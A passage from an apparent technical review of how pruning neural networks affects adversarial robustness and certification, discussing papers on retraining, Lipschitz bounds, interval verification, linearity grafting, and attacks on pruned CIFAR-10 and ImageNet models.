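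For whole filters, the closest evidence comes from Lemaire and colleagues, who got better accuracy with a budget that falls slowly at first than with one that falls at a constant rate. But their schedule also slows down at the end, so the gain may come from the slow start or the slow end.

### Starting again with fresh weights

A learned mask determines how many neurons each layer keeps and which ones, along with their trained weights. To separate the effect of the layer sizes from the effect of keeping those particular neurons, researchers can train a network with the same layer sizes from new random weights. The mask affects this network only through the number of neurons in each layer.

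Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, ran this test on six structured pruning methods. They trained the small network either for as many epochs as the large one or, because each epoch is cheaper, for roughly the same amount of computation. These are some of their results for removing the filters with the smallest weights:

| Pruned network and data | Fine-tuned | Fresh weights, same epochs | Fresh weights, same computation |
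|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.41% | 93.62% | 93.78% |
| ResNet-56 (version B), CIFAR-10 | 92.67% | 92.54% | 93.05% |
| ResNet-34 (version B), ImageNet | 72.29% | 72.55% | 72.91% |

Fresh weights did at least as well as fine-tuned ones when trained with the same amount of computation. Li and colleagues had found that fresh weights did worse in a pruned ResNet-56, with an error of 8.69%. Liu, Sun and colleagues got errors between 6.9% and 7.5% with fresh weights in the two pruned versions of that network, so Li and colleagues probably trained theirs less well. The amount of training matters, though. In three pruned versions of VGG-16 on ImageNet, fresh weights lost more accuracy than fine-tuned ones when trained for the same number of epochs.

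Two of the six methods, including network slimming, learn a scaling factor for each structure during training. For these too, Liu, Sun and colleagues found that training the pruned network from fresh weights worked about as well as fine-tuning the surviving weights, or better. The mask was still useful because training the large network determined the layer sizes.

Later work disputes this finding because of how Liu, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned for 20 epochs at the lowest learning rate of the original training, while the fresh networks trained for at least 90 epochs. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) fine-tuned for 90 epochs with a decaying learning rate and found that the pruned networks then beat fresh ones. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, agree that the result depends on the learning rate. Inherited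 weights are better if fine-tuning can use a larger learning rate, and otherwise the original finding mostly holds. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found that fine-tuning generally did better than training from scratch, by a wide margin on ImageNet.

Longer fine-tuning also means more total computation, so a fair test has to give the fresh network more too. If a large network trains for 90 epochs and the pruned one, which needs 2.31 times fewer operations, trains for another 90, the fresh network should get about 298 epochs. On ImageNet, Liu, Sun and colleagues trained it for at most 180 epochs, twice the usual 90.

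Learned masks may benefit more from keeping their weights, because the weights have adapted to the closing gates. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that its method, which trains the mask and weights together, beats retraining from fresh random weights, and cites three other papers with similar results. These results are all for clean accuracy, and robust accuracy may respond differently to retraining.

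Fine-tuning also affects the interpretation of the ImageNet results from Gallego-Posada's team. With half the filters removed from each layer, their gated ResNet-50 had an error of 27.89%, about 1.3 points lower than magnitude pruning with 20 epochs of fine-tuning. But when Wang, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a magnitude-pruned ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with a better learning rate schedule, its error was 25.23%, with about the same number of operations. The two teams may have distributed the cuts among the layers differently, and the extra epochs helped too, so this doesn't prove that magnitude pruning chooses better filters. Still, better fine-tuning lowered the error of magnitude pruning by about 4 points, roughly three times the gated network's original lead.

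## Why removing a neuron can raise or lower sensitivity to small input changes

One theoretical argument implies that removing neurons makes a network's output change less when an attacker slightly alters the input, and another implies that the output changes more. Both arguments are correct, but they concern different quantities.

### Two opposing arguments

The argument in favour of pruning starts from an upper bound. In a network with one hidden layer, let neuron $k$ have incoming weights $w_k$ and outgoing weight $a_k$. If an attacker changes each input coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, the neuron's weighted sum changes by at most $\varepsilon\|w_k\|_1$, where $\|w_k\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the network's output changes by at most

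$$\varepsilon\sum_k |a_k|\,\|w_k\|_1.$$

No term in the sum is negative, so removing a neuron can only lower the bound. For deeper networks, a similar bound multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) uses such a bound to argue that sparser networks are more robust. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also found sparse networks more robust than dense ones, but only up to the sparsity at which they lost too much capacity.

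The opposite argument is that a network with fewer neurons needs steeper slopes to fit the same data. The steepness measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons that fits $n$ typical examples must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{n/m}$. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved this for ReLU networks up to a logarithmic factor:

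$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m\,\log(C\,m\,n\,d)}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of input coordinates, and $c$ and $C$ are constants. The inputs are random points on a sphere, the labels are random values of $+1$ or $-1$, and the network's mean squared error is at most 1/2. The result holds with high probability, however large the weights are. If we ignore the logarithm, removing three quarters of the neurons doubles the lowest sensitivity the network can have.

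Bubeck and colleagues estimate that a network needs roughly one neuron for every $d$ examples to fit the data, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each example, but roughly one neuron per example to fit it with low sensitivity to small input changes. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 examples with 3,072 coordinates each, so fitting it would take about 16 neurons, and fitting it with low sensitivity would take about 50,000.

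Shmalo also proved a version of this limit in which $m$ is replaced by the number of distinct places where the function bends, so removing a duplicate neuron, or one that never switches on or off, leaves the limit unchanged. The limit applies only to networks that fit some of the randomness in the labels, so it can stop applying if the network no longer memorizes noise after pruning.

The norm argument gives an upper bound on sensitivity when the surviving weights stay fixed. Shmalo's theorem gives a lower bound for any network that fits the data, including one retrained after pruning. Pruning can lower the upper bound, but retraining can then make the network more sensitive again.

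### A network with two neurons

Even without retraining, a lower bound on sensitivity doesn't guarantee lower sensitivity, because neurons can cancel each other's changes. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons, A and B, which assigns an input to the positive class if its score is above 0:

$$f(x)=\underbrace{\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2+2)}_{A}-\underbrace{\mathrm{relu}(x_2+1)}_{B}$$

At the origin, A is 2 and B is 1, so the score is 1. If an attacker can change each input by at most $\varepsilon$, A can change by up to $2\varepsilon$ and B by up to $\varepsilon$. The norm bound therefore allows the score to fall by up to $3\varepsilon$, so it guarantees a positive score only for $\varepsilon$ below 1/3.

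The network is actually much more robust. As long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 1, both sums stay at or above zero, and

$$f(x)=(x_1+x_2+2)-(x_2+1)=x_1+1.$$

The two neurons' responses to $x_2$ cancel exactly, so the score stays positive for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

If we remove B and subtract 1 to keep the score at the origin unchanged, the new score is $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2+2)-1$. The norm bound becomes $2\varepsilon$, so the guarantee rises to 1/2. But the attacker can now lower the score through both inputs, and it reaches 0 at $x_1=x_2=-1/2$, so the true limit falls from 1 to 1/2.

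Changing one sign reverses the effect. If B is $\mathrm{relu}(1-x_2)$ instead, the score near the origin is $x_1+2x_2+1$, so B adds to the sensitivity:

| Score | Guaranteed by the norm bound | True limit |
|---|---|---|
| A − B, with B = relu($x_2+1$) | 1/3 | 1 |
| A − B, with B = relu($1-x_2$) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A − 1, after removing B | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Removing B halves the true limit in the first network and raises it by 50% in the second. Whether two neurons cancel depends on the signs of their weights, but the norm bound depends only on the absolute values, so it is the same for both networks.

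### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to an input can change the network's prediction. It covers only that input, type of change and $\varepsilon$. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier finds a certificate. It is a lower limit on the network's true robust accuracy, because the verifier may fail to certify some predictions that are robust. Accuracy under an attack is an upper limit, because the attack may miss adversarial examples.

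The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and can vary by $r$ on either side, its weighted sums have

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with 0. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the recent leading methods of certified training, which trains a network to be easy to certify, build on these bounds.

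In the first two-neuron network, with $\varepsilon=0.4$, A lies between 1.2 and 2.8 and B between 0.6 and 1.4. The lowest score these ranges allow is $1.2-1.4=-0.2$, so the method can't certify the prediction, even though the true minimum is 0.6. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest A, which needs $x_2=-0.4$, with the highest B, which needs $x_2=+0.4$. Both neurons stay on throughout, so ReLU doesn't cause the error. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) likewise shows that interval bounds can be far too wide even in linear networks.

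A verifier that tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs would derive the formula $x_1+1$ and certify the prediction for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. Removing B would raise the interval certificate from 1/3 to 1/2 but lower this verifier's certificate from 1 to 1/2. Whether pruning improves a certificate can therefore depend on the verifier.

Interval bounds also loosen as networks get wider. In the experiments of *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), wider networks still had higher certified accuracy on the training set, though the gains diminished. The extra capacity seems to have outweighed the looser bounds, so a narrower network isn't necessarily easier to certify after training.

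### Neurons that may switch on or off

Better verifiers have difficulty mainly with unstable neurons, whose weighted sum can be either negative or positive within the allowed changes. A neuron that is always on passes its sum through unchanged, and one that is always off outputs 0. Both are linear, so the verifier can treat them exactly. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the verifier can delete an always-off neuron from the calculation without any error. This deletion is only safe for the input being checked, since the neuron may switch on for another image.

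For an unstable neuron, the verifier usually replaces ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it. If the neuron's sum ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line rises from an output of 0 at −1 to an output of 3 at 3. At a sum of 0, this line allows an output of 0.75, although ReLU gives 0. These errors add up through the layers. The verifier can remove a neuron's error by considering the "on" and "off" cases separately, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes. But each split can double the work, and *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) puts the worst case at about $2^U$ cases for $U$ unstable neurons. Reducing $U$ from 20 to 10 would lower that worst case from about a million cases to 1,024.

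Removing an unstable neuron eliminates both the error and the need to split. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, tested this on a seven-layer convolutional network. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their initial values and retrained them. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at $\varepsilon=2/255$ for network slimming:

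| Training | Channels left | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | 35% | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% |
| Certified | 100% | 54.1% | not reported | 43.0% |
| Certified | 79% | 59.2% | not reported | 47.5% |

With adversarial training, pruning raised verified accuracy from 1.5% to 26.0% but lowered accuracy under attack from 68.6% to 49.6%. Each network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between its verified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The verifier spent an average of 279 seconds per image on the unpruned network, close to its limit of 300, so it probably ran out of time on most images. Pruning made the network much easier to verify, but there is no evidence that it made the network more robust.

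The results for certified training are more encouraging, because clean and verified accuracy both rose. However, Li, Chen and colleagues reported the best of all the pruned versions, which favours pruning. They also verified only 200 images per network, so the gain of 4.5 points corresponds to nine images, although they averaged it over five training runs. At $\varepsilon=8/255$, network slimming raised verified accuracy by only half a point, from 29.3% to 29.8%.

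### Straightening neurons instead of removing them

A neuron can be easy to verify without outputting 0. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the ReLU of selected neurons with a line $az+b$, where $z$ is the neuron's weighted sum and training adjusts $a$ and $b$. Pruning is the special case $a=b=0$. In convolutional layers, the paper treats each position in a channel as a separate neuron, so setting one to 0 doesn't remove a filter or make the network smaller.

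They start from an adversarially trained network and select neurons that are unstable for many images but matter little to the output. After replacing them, they fine-tune the whole network for 100 epochs. The table shows a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, with PGD of 100 steps and 100 restarts as the attack:

| Change | Unstable neurons | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
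|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 80.0% | 62.2% | 37.4% |
| Half the neurons set to 0 | 5.6% | 73.2% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
| Half replaced with lines | 5.4% | 74.1% | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| 80% replaced with lines | 1.9% | 61.2% | 48.3% | 44.4% |

Verified accuracy rises by 13 points when half the neurons become linear. Setting the neurons to 0 accounts for 11 of those points, and the learned lines add the other two and preserve slightly more clean accuracy. With 80% of the neurons replaced, the verifier can prove almost every prediction that survives the attack, but verified accuracy falls because the network makes many more mistakes.

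Verified accuracy can depend heavily on which neurons are replaced. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, replacing the half that mattered least to the output gave a verified accuracy of 2.1%. Choosing neurons by their instability as well raised it to 39.1%, but clean accuracy was 62.2% instead of 82.4%. Pruning neurons based only on their importance to the output may therefore do little for certification.

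Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, also favour neurons with wide ranges and large outgoing weights, since these loosen the next layer's bounds most. On a network with 17 million parameters, this raised verified accuracy to 32.3%, from 9.4% for their reproduction of the earlier method. On the small network from the table, their method reached 51.6% verified accuracy and 57.2% accuracy under attack. MTL-IBP, a certified training method from 2023, reached 57.0% and 62.0% on the same network, but took 183 minutes to train instead of 39. MTL-IBP also left more neurons unstable (7.4% compared with 5.1%), so fewer unstable neurons don't always mean higher verified accuracy.

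Han and Kim also present a proof that replacing an unstable ReLU with a line of slope at most 1 can't raise the network's local Lipschitz constant, its sensitivity near a given input. But their proof compares the widths of computed bounds, and the claim is false for the true constant. For example, if two identical neurons cancel, the output is $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x)=0$, which doesn't change with $x$. Replacing the first neuron with the line $0.4x$ makes the output change by up to 0.6 for each unit change in $x$.

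*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) keeps the neurons but trains them to be stable. However, as *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out, a certificate for a modified network doesn't cover the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a condition for transferring it: the pruned network's lead over every other class must be more than $2\tau$, where no output differs between the two networks by more than $\tau$ anywhere in the allowed region. With a single score, as in the two-neuron example, a lead of more than $\tau$ is enough. Removing B changes the score by up to $\varepsilon$, and the pruned score is at least $1-2\varepsilon$, so the certificate transfers only for $\varepsilon$ below 1/3, which is no better than the norm bound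 on the original network.

### A theorem that pruning cannot hurt

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, apply the norm argument to reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy learns to choose actions that earn rewards. An attacker alters what the policy observes by at most $\varepsilon$, but not the true state of the environment. Let $V(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ without an attack, with later rewards counting for less, and $\tilde V(s)$ the same under the worst attack. The theorem is

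$$\max_s\big\{V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big\}\le\alpha\,c\,\varepsilon\,\tilde L,\qquad \tilde L=\prod_\ell\min\Big\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1\|W_\ell\|_\infty}\Big\}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ depends on the rewards, and $c$ depends on how randomly the policy acts. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. $\|W\|_1$ is the largest column sum of the weights' absolute values, and $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest row sum. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these norms, so pruning can't raise the bound.

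The theorem assumes a feedforward network whose activation functions have limited slope (the formula above is for slopes of at most 1, as with ReLU). The policy must either add normally distributed noise of fixed size to its actions or choose from a list of actions using softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The weights that remain after pruning must also stay unchanged. The theorem covers whole neurons as well as individual weights, because removing a neuron amounts to setting all its weights to zero.

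The theorem is about a bound on sensitivity, which the title doesn't mention. In the first two-neuron network, removing B lowers the bound $\tilde L$ from $\sqrt6\approx2.45$ to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. But the true sensitivity near the origin, with input changes measured by ordinary distance, rises from 1 to 1.41. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and that pruning doesn't always lower a tighter, local bound.

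The bound is probably too loose to rule anything out in their experiments. They discount future rewards by 1% per step, which makes $\alpha$ about 19,800 times the largest reward per step, but $V$ and $\tilde V$ can never differ by more than 200 times that reward. With their noise and $\varepsilon$ for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the bound is informative only if $\tilde L$ is below about 0.03, whereas a single 256 × 256 layer like theirs would typically start training with a norm above 10.

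The theorem also compares each policy's reward under attack with that same policy's reward without an attack. Suppose a policy gets a reward of 100 normally and 60 under attack, and its pruned version gets 50 and 45. Pruning has reduced the loss from the attack from 40 to 5, but the pruned policy still does worse under attack. If every weight is removed, the policy's actions no longer depend on its observations, so the attack doesn't reduce its reward at all. A separate theorem in the paper adds a term for the performance lost through pruning, and that term can be larger than the improvement in the bound.

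Pedley and colleagues tested pruning on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with four attacks and five training runs per setting. They removed individual weights gradually during training, so the theorem's assumption of fixed weights didn't hold. For each method, they picked the sparsity with the best average of normal and attacked performance. At that sparsity, the average reward under attack was between 0.90 and 1.37 times the unpruned policy's, and 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and method did better than the unpruned policy. The exception was a straight-through version of magnitude pruning on Walker2d, which earned 10% less both with and without attacks.

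Choosing the best sparsity after seeing the results makes pruning look better than it would in practice. Removing weights at random also gave the highest average reward under attack on all three robots, so the gains don't seem to depend on identifying particular weights. Results also varied between training runs. On Walker2d, the worst runs under attack earned 0.53 times the unpruned baseline with magnitude pruning and 0.22 times with the straight-through version. The worst runs fell below the baseline in seven of the 12 combinations of robot and method. The paper doesn't make clear whether that baseline is an average or also a worst run, but these results don't support its claim that the gains persist across training runs.

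### Deleting the most fragile neurons

If attacks work through a few fragile neurons, deleting those neurons might seem an obvious defence. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, tried this. They measured a neuron's fragility by the smallest change to its output that would change the predicted class. For neurons that feed directly into the class scores, the change needed to make class $j$ overtake the correct class $y$ is

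$$\Delta=\frac{\text{score}_y-\text{score}_j}{w_j-w_y},$$

where $w_j$ and $w_y$ are the neuron's weights on the two scores. If the scores are 5 and 3 and the weights are $w_j=0.5$ and $w_y=0.1$, the neuron's output has to rise by 5. A smaller $\Delta$ means a more fragile neuron.

An attacker can exploit these neurons. On an ordinarily trained ImageNet network, an attack that altered the image to change one chosen neuron succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% for PGD. On CIFAR-10, attacking one neuron succeeded 34.1% of the time, but trying 16 neurons in turn succeeded 99.9% of the time, the same as PGD.

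Removing the most fragile 20% of neurons lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Suri and Evans found no amount of pruning that improved robustness while keeping the network accurate, whether they had trained it ordinarily or adversarially. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least fragile, made almost no difference. The outputs of many of those neurons barely varied across the dataset, so the network probably didn't need them.

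One likely reason is that a neuron with a large influence on the class scores is both fragile and useful. The measure also doesn't account for how easily an attacker can change the neuron's output by altering the image, or whether other neurons would cancel the effect. In both two-neuron networks above, A and B each have a $\Delta$ of 1, yet removing B makes one network less robust and the other more robust. Retraining after pruning might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but Suri and Evans don't report doing it.

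Suri and Evans then trained a network with a penalty on relying too much on any one neuron. It kept 92.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and PGD at $\varepsilon=8/255$ succeeded 49.5% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an adversarially trained network. They concluded that their network was more robust. But their attack on 16 neurons succeeded 66.9% of the time on the new network and only 47.9% on the adversarially trained one. This reverses the ranking and shows that PGD overestimated the new network's robustness.

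## What attacks show about ordinarily trained networks after pruning

In theory, pruning can make a network more or less sensitive to small input changes, so researchers have attacked networks before and after pruning. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that removing filters makes networks more robust, but two years later Zhong and colleagues concluded that pruned networks are fragile. Both teams tested ordinarily trained ResNet-56 and VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10.

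### Gains after light pruning

Jordao and Pedrini scored the filters of a trained network by how well their outputs helped predict the class. They removed the lowest-scoring filters all at once (10% of the filters in ResNet-56) and fine-tuned the network for 200 epochs on clean images. They then attacked it with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

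| Network | Removed | Under FGSM | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | Filters | +3.68 | +0.60 |
| ResNet-56 | Whole layers | +3.20 | +0.84 |
| ResNet-56 | Both | +0.36 | −0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | Filters | +0.64 | +0.37 |
| MobileNetV2 | Whole layers | +1.44 | +0.15 |
| VGG-16 | Filters | −2.21 | +0.89 |

Pruning raised ResNet-56's accuracy under attack from 21.60% to 25.28%, the largest gain in the table, but the pruned network still misclassified about three quarters of the altered images. VGG-16's accuracy under attack fell even though its clean accuracy rose. Across several rounds of pruning, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack were only weakly correlated, at 0.31 or less.

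With 10,000 test images, the random choice of images could explain a difference of about one point, but not 3.68. However, training the same network twice can also give different results, and Jordao and Pedrini don't report repeated runs.

The choice of which filters to prune seems to have little effect on robustness. Jordao and Pedrini pruned ResNet-56 using five ways of scoring filters, and each raised accuracy under FGSM, by between 3.00 and 4.29 points. The surviving weights may not matter much either. When they gave the pruned network random weights and trained it from scratch, the gain was 3.64 points in one version and 1.64 in another that differed only in the number of epochs. A third version, which started from the unpruned network's weights at epoch 50, gained 1.40 points.

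Training length alone can therefore change the result by two points, more than half of the original gain, and the fine-tuned network trained for 200 more epochs than the unpruned one. Fine-tuning the unpruned network for another 200 epochs would show how much of the gain comes from pruning, but Jordao and Pedrini don't report this test.

They also removed filters one at a time, without fine-tuning. For about 8% of the filters, removal raised accuracy under FGSM without lowering clean accuracy. When they allowed clean accuracy to fall by up to one point, the share rose to 80%. A filter counts even if removing it leads to only one more attacked test image being classified correctly, so these percentages don't measure how large the gains were. But since four fifths of the filters qualify under the looser test, a few especially harmful ones are unlikely to explain the result. Removing a single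 layer never passed the stricter test, and fewer than 20% of layers passed the looser one.

In another experiment, Jordao and Pedrini altered images to attack one network and tested them on another, to imitate an attacker who doesn't know about the pruning. The pruned ResNet-56 correctly classified 32.73% of the images made for the unpruned network, compared with 25.28% of those made for itself. The unpruned network did slightly better, correctly classifying 33.91% of the images made for the pruned one. Jordao and Pedrini count the pruned network's result as a further benefit of pruning, but attacks usually get weaker when used on a different network, and pruning doesn't seem to add to this.

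### Mixed results after heavier pruning

Zhong and colleagues pruned much more, mostly removing about 44% of the arithmetic. They applied 13 structured methods and variants to the same trained networks and allowed about 300 epochs of fine-tuning or retraining. Their strongest attack was PGD with three steps of 2/255 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The table shows accuracy under this attack for three residual networks of different depths. Where they reported several checkpoints (saved versions of the same network from different epochs), the table uses the one with the best clean accuracy.

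| Method | ResNet-32 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 35.40% | 42.58% | 50.85% |
| GAL | 38.32% | 47.36% | 57.55% |
| SFP | 30.18% | 44.10% | 52.57% |
| FPGM | 32.32% | 43.55% | 52.46% |
| L1Norm-B | 28.91% | 41.79% | 44.86% |
| CC | 30.40% | 37.85% | 38.24% |
| LRF | 30.07% | 34.86% | 42.15% |
| HRank | not reported | 32.51% | 35.72% |

Most of these differences don't show up in clean accuracy. On ResNet-56, LRF had a clean accuracy of 93.93% and FPGM 93.60%, both slightly above the unpruned network's 93.24%, but their accuracies under attack were almost nine points apart. LRF removes filters that a combination of the others can replace, while FPGM removes those most similar to the rest. The two rules sound similar, so the reason for the large gap under attack isn't obvious.

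"Fragile" fits HRank, LRF and CC, but not every method. SFP zeroes the filters with the smallest weights after each epoch but lets them grow back. On the two deeper networks, SFP and FPGM both did slightly better under attack than the unpruned versions. GAL beat the unpruned versions of all three networks, but its clean accuracy was lower, and on ResNet-56 it removed only 22% of the arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues include GAL in their full results but not in their main comparison.

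With about 62.5% of the network pruned, no method in the paper's tables matched the unpruned network's accuracy under PGD attack at any of the three depths. On ResNet-56, the best checkpoint from any method had 38.95% accuracy under PGD.

That checkpoint came from Zhong and colleagues' own method, SR-GKP, and had a clean accuracy of 92.69%. Another checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run had 92.93% on clean images but only 32.01% under PGD. Under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first had 36.53% and the second 21.15%. These measurements are so unstable that two versions of one network can have almost the same clean accuracy but differ by 7 or even 15 points under attack. Zhong and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so their results can't reliably rank methods that are only a few points apart. Their charts also show each method's best checkpoint for each attack, which favours methods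 that produce many checkpoints.

Both studies used some of the same rules for choosing which filters to prune. In Jordao and Pedrini's experiment, HRank raised ResNet-56's accuracy under FGSM by 3.18 points. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, it lowered the same architecture's accuracy by 10 points under PGD and by 20 under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Removing the filters with the smallest weights raised accuracy by 3.75 points in the first study. In the second, it lowered accuracy by 0.79 points under PGD and raised it by 1.66 under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The choice of rule therefore can't explain the disagreement. The amount of pruning is a likelier cause, since Zhong and colleagues' results got worse as pruning increased from 44% to 62.5%, but the two teams also fine-tuned and attacked their networks differently.

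Spare capacity may play a part too. In the first study, ResNet-56 gained more than the much shallower VGG-16. In the second, FPGM and SFP lost accuracy on ResNet-32 but gained it on the deeper networks. Other methods don't follow this pattern. LRF, for example, lost more as the networks got deeper.

### Do pruned networks rely more on fine detail?

Zhong and colleagues suggest that pruned networks are fragile because their reduced capacity may lead them to rely on easy clues in an image's high frequencies. High frequencies are fine detail and sharp edges, while low frequencies are smooth changes in brightness and colour. Fine detail often helps to predict the class, but an attacker can change it without altering what a person sees.

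To test this, they removed the low frequencies from the CIFAR-10 test images and measured how well each ResNet-56 classified what was left. A cut-off between 0 and 1 set how much they removed. The table gives results for a cut-off of 0.5.

| ResNet-56 | Clean images | Fine detail only | Three-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 93.24% | 50.77% | 42.58% |
| CC | 94.04% | 57.49% | 37.85% |
| NPPM | 93.55% | 55.47% | 37.12% |
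| L1Norm-B | 92.62% | 56.06% | 41.79% |

All three pruned networks were better than the unpruned one at classifying fine detail alone. L1Norm-B was about as good at it as the other two, but it lost less than one point under PGD, while the other two lost about five. With a cut-off of 0.7, which leaves only the finest detail, L1Norm-B had the highest accuracy of the four (27.15%), and NPPM fell below the unpruned network. So in this small sample, using fine detail doesn't go along with fragility. The comparison leaves out the networks that would have been most useful to test: HRank's, which lost the most under attack, and FPGM's, which lost nothing.

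The reasoning also has a gap, because a network that can classify images from fine detail alone doesn't necessarily depend on that detail when it has the whole image. Removing only the fine detail would test dependence more directly. Zhong and colleagues show this test for one picture of a frog, which a pruned network misclassified without the fine detail, but they give no figures for the whole test set.

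Their method, SR-GKP, builds on the same idea. It removes kernels, the 3 × 3 slices of a filter that each read one input channel, and it prefers to keep smooth ones, whose neighbouring weights are similar. Smooth kernels respond less to fine detail. The measure of roughness is

$$\sum_i\ \sum_{j\ \text{next to}\ i} \big|k_j^2-k_i^2\big|,$$

where $k_i$ is the weight at position $i$ and a low total means a smooth kernel. As printed, the formula compares squared weights, so it ignores their signs. A kernel that alternates between +1 and −1 would count as perfectly smooth, although it responds strongly to fine detail. This may be a misprint.

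If the explanation were right, keeping smoother filters should make a network more robust. Zhong and colleagues tried this by adding the smoothness measure to SFP, again on ResNet-56:

| Weight given to smoothness | Clean accuracy | Three-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.15% | 44.10% |
| 10% | 93.09% | 41.41% |
| 25% | 92.26% | 36.64% |
| 50% | 81.83% | 28.45% |

Instead, even the smallest weight lowered accuracy under attack by almost three points, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the technique suits kernels but not whole filters. Yet SR-GKP's accuracy under PGD was only 0.4 points higher than that of an earlier kernel method that ignores smoothness (43.85% compared with 43.46%). Two checkpoints of one run differed by far more than that. High frequencies may still matter, but these experiments give little evidence that they explain why some pruned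 networks are fragile.

### What weak attacks can miss

A more basic problem with both studies is that their attacks were weak. The unpruned VGG-16 in Zhong and colleagues' study kept 64.99% accuracy under three-step PGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained to resist PGD kept only 45.8% under twenty steps at the same limit. An ordinarily trained network is very unlikely to be the more robust of the two. Three steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from where the attack starts, so the attack can't reach the full limit unless it starts from a random point.

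Stronger attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to almost zero. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested a defence that converts each pixel value to a discrete code. Its inventors had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, with perturbations limited to 0.031 (about 8/255). A better attack reduced this to 0%, which Athalye and his co-authors describe as no measurable improvement over ordinary networks. AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks, should also reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to 0% or close to it. Neither Jordao and Pedrini nor Zhong and colleagues ran AutoAttack.

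If so, true robust accuracy at 8/255 is close to zero both before and after pruning, so it can't have risen by 3.68 points. The pruned ResNet-56 still classified about 2,500 of the 10,000 test images correctly under FGSM. For nearly all of these images, some altered version within the limit must then fool the network, but FGSM didn't find it.

FGSM can miss such images because it always moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. Suppose a network misclassifies an image when the pixels move by between 2/255 and 6/255 in the direction of the gradient, but gets it right again at 8/255. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ misses the mistake, while an attack with small steps finds it. The gradient can also change direction along the way, and a one-step attack can't adjust to the change.

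When a pruned network gains a few points of accuracy under a weak attack like FGSM at 8/255, we therefore can't tell why from that result alone. The network may need slightly larger changes before it fails, which would be a real improvement, though at sizes far below 8/255. Or its gradients may have become less useful to the attack, without any change in how close the nearest adversarial example is.

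Athalye and his co-authors write that a network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. They reject the argument that weak attacks are realistic because some attackers have little computing power. Someone who has obtained a pruned network from a small device can take as long as necessary to attack it.

### A pruning defence that failed

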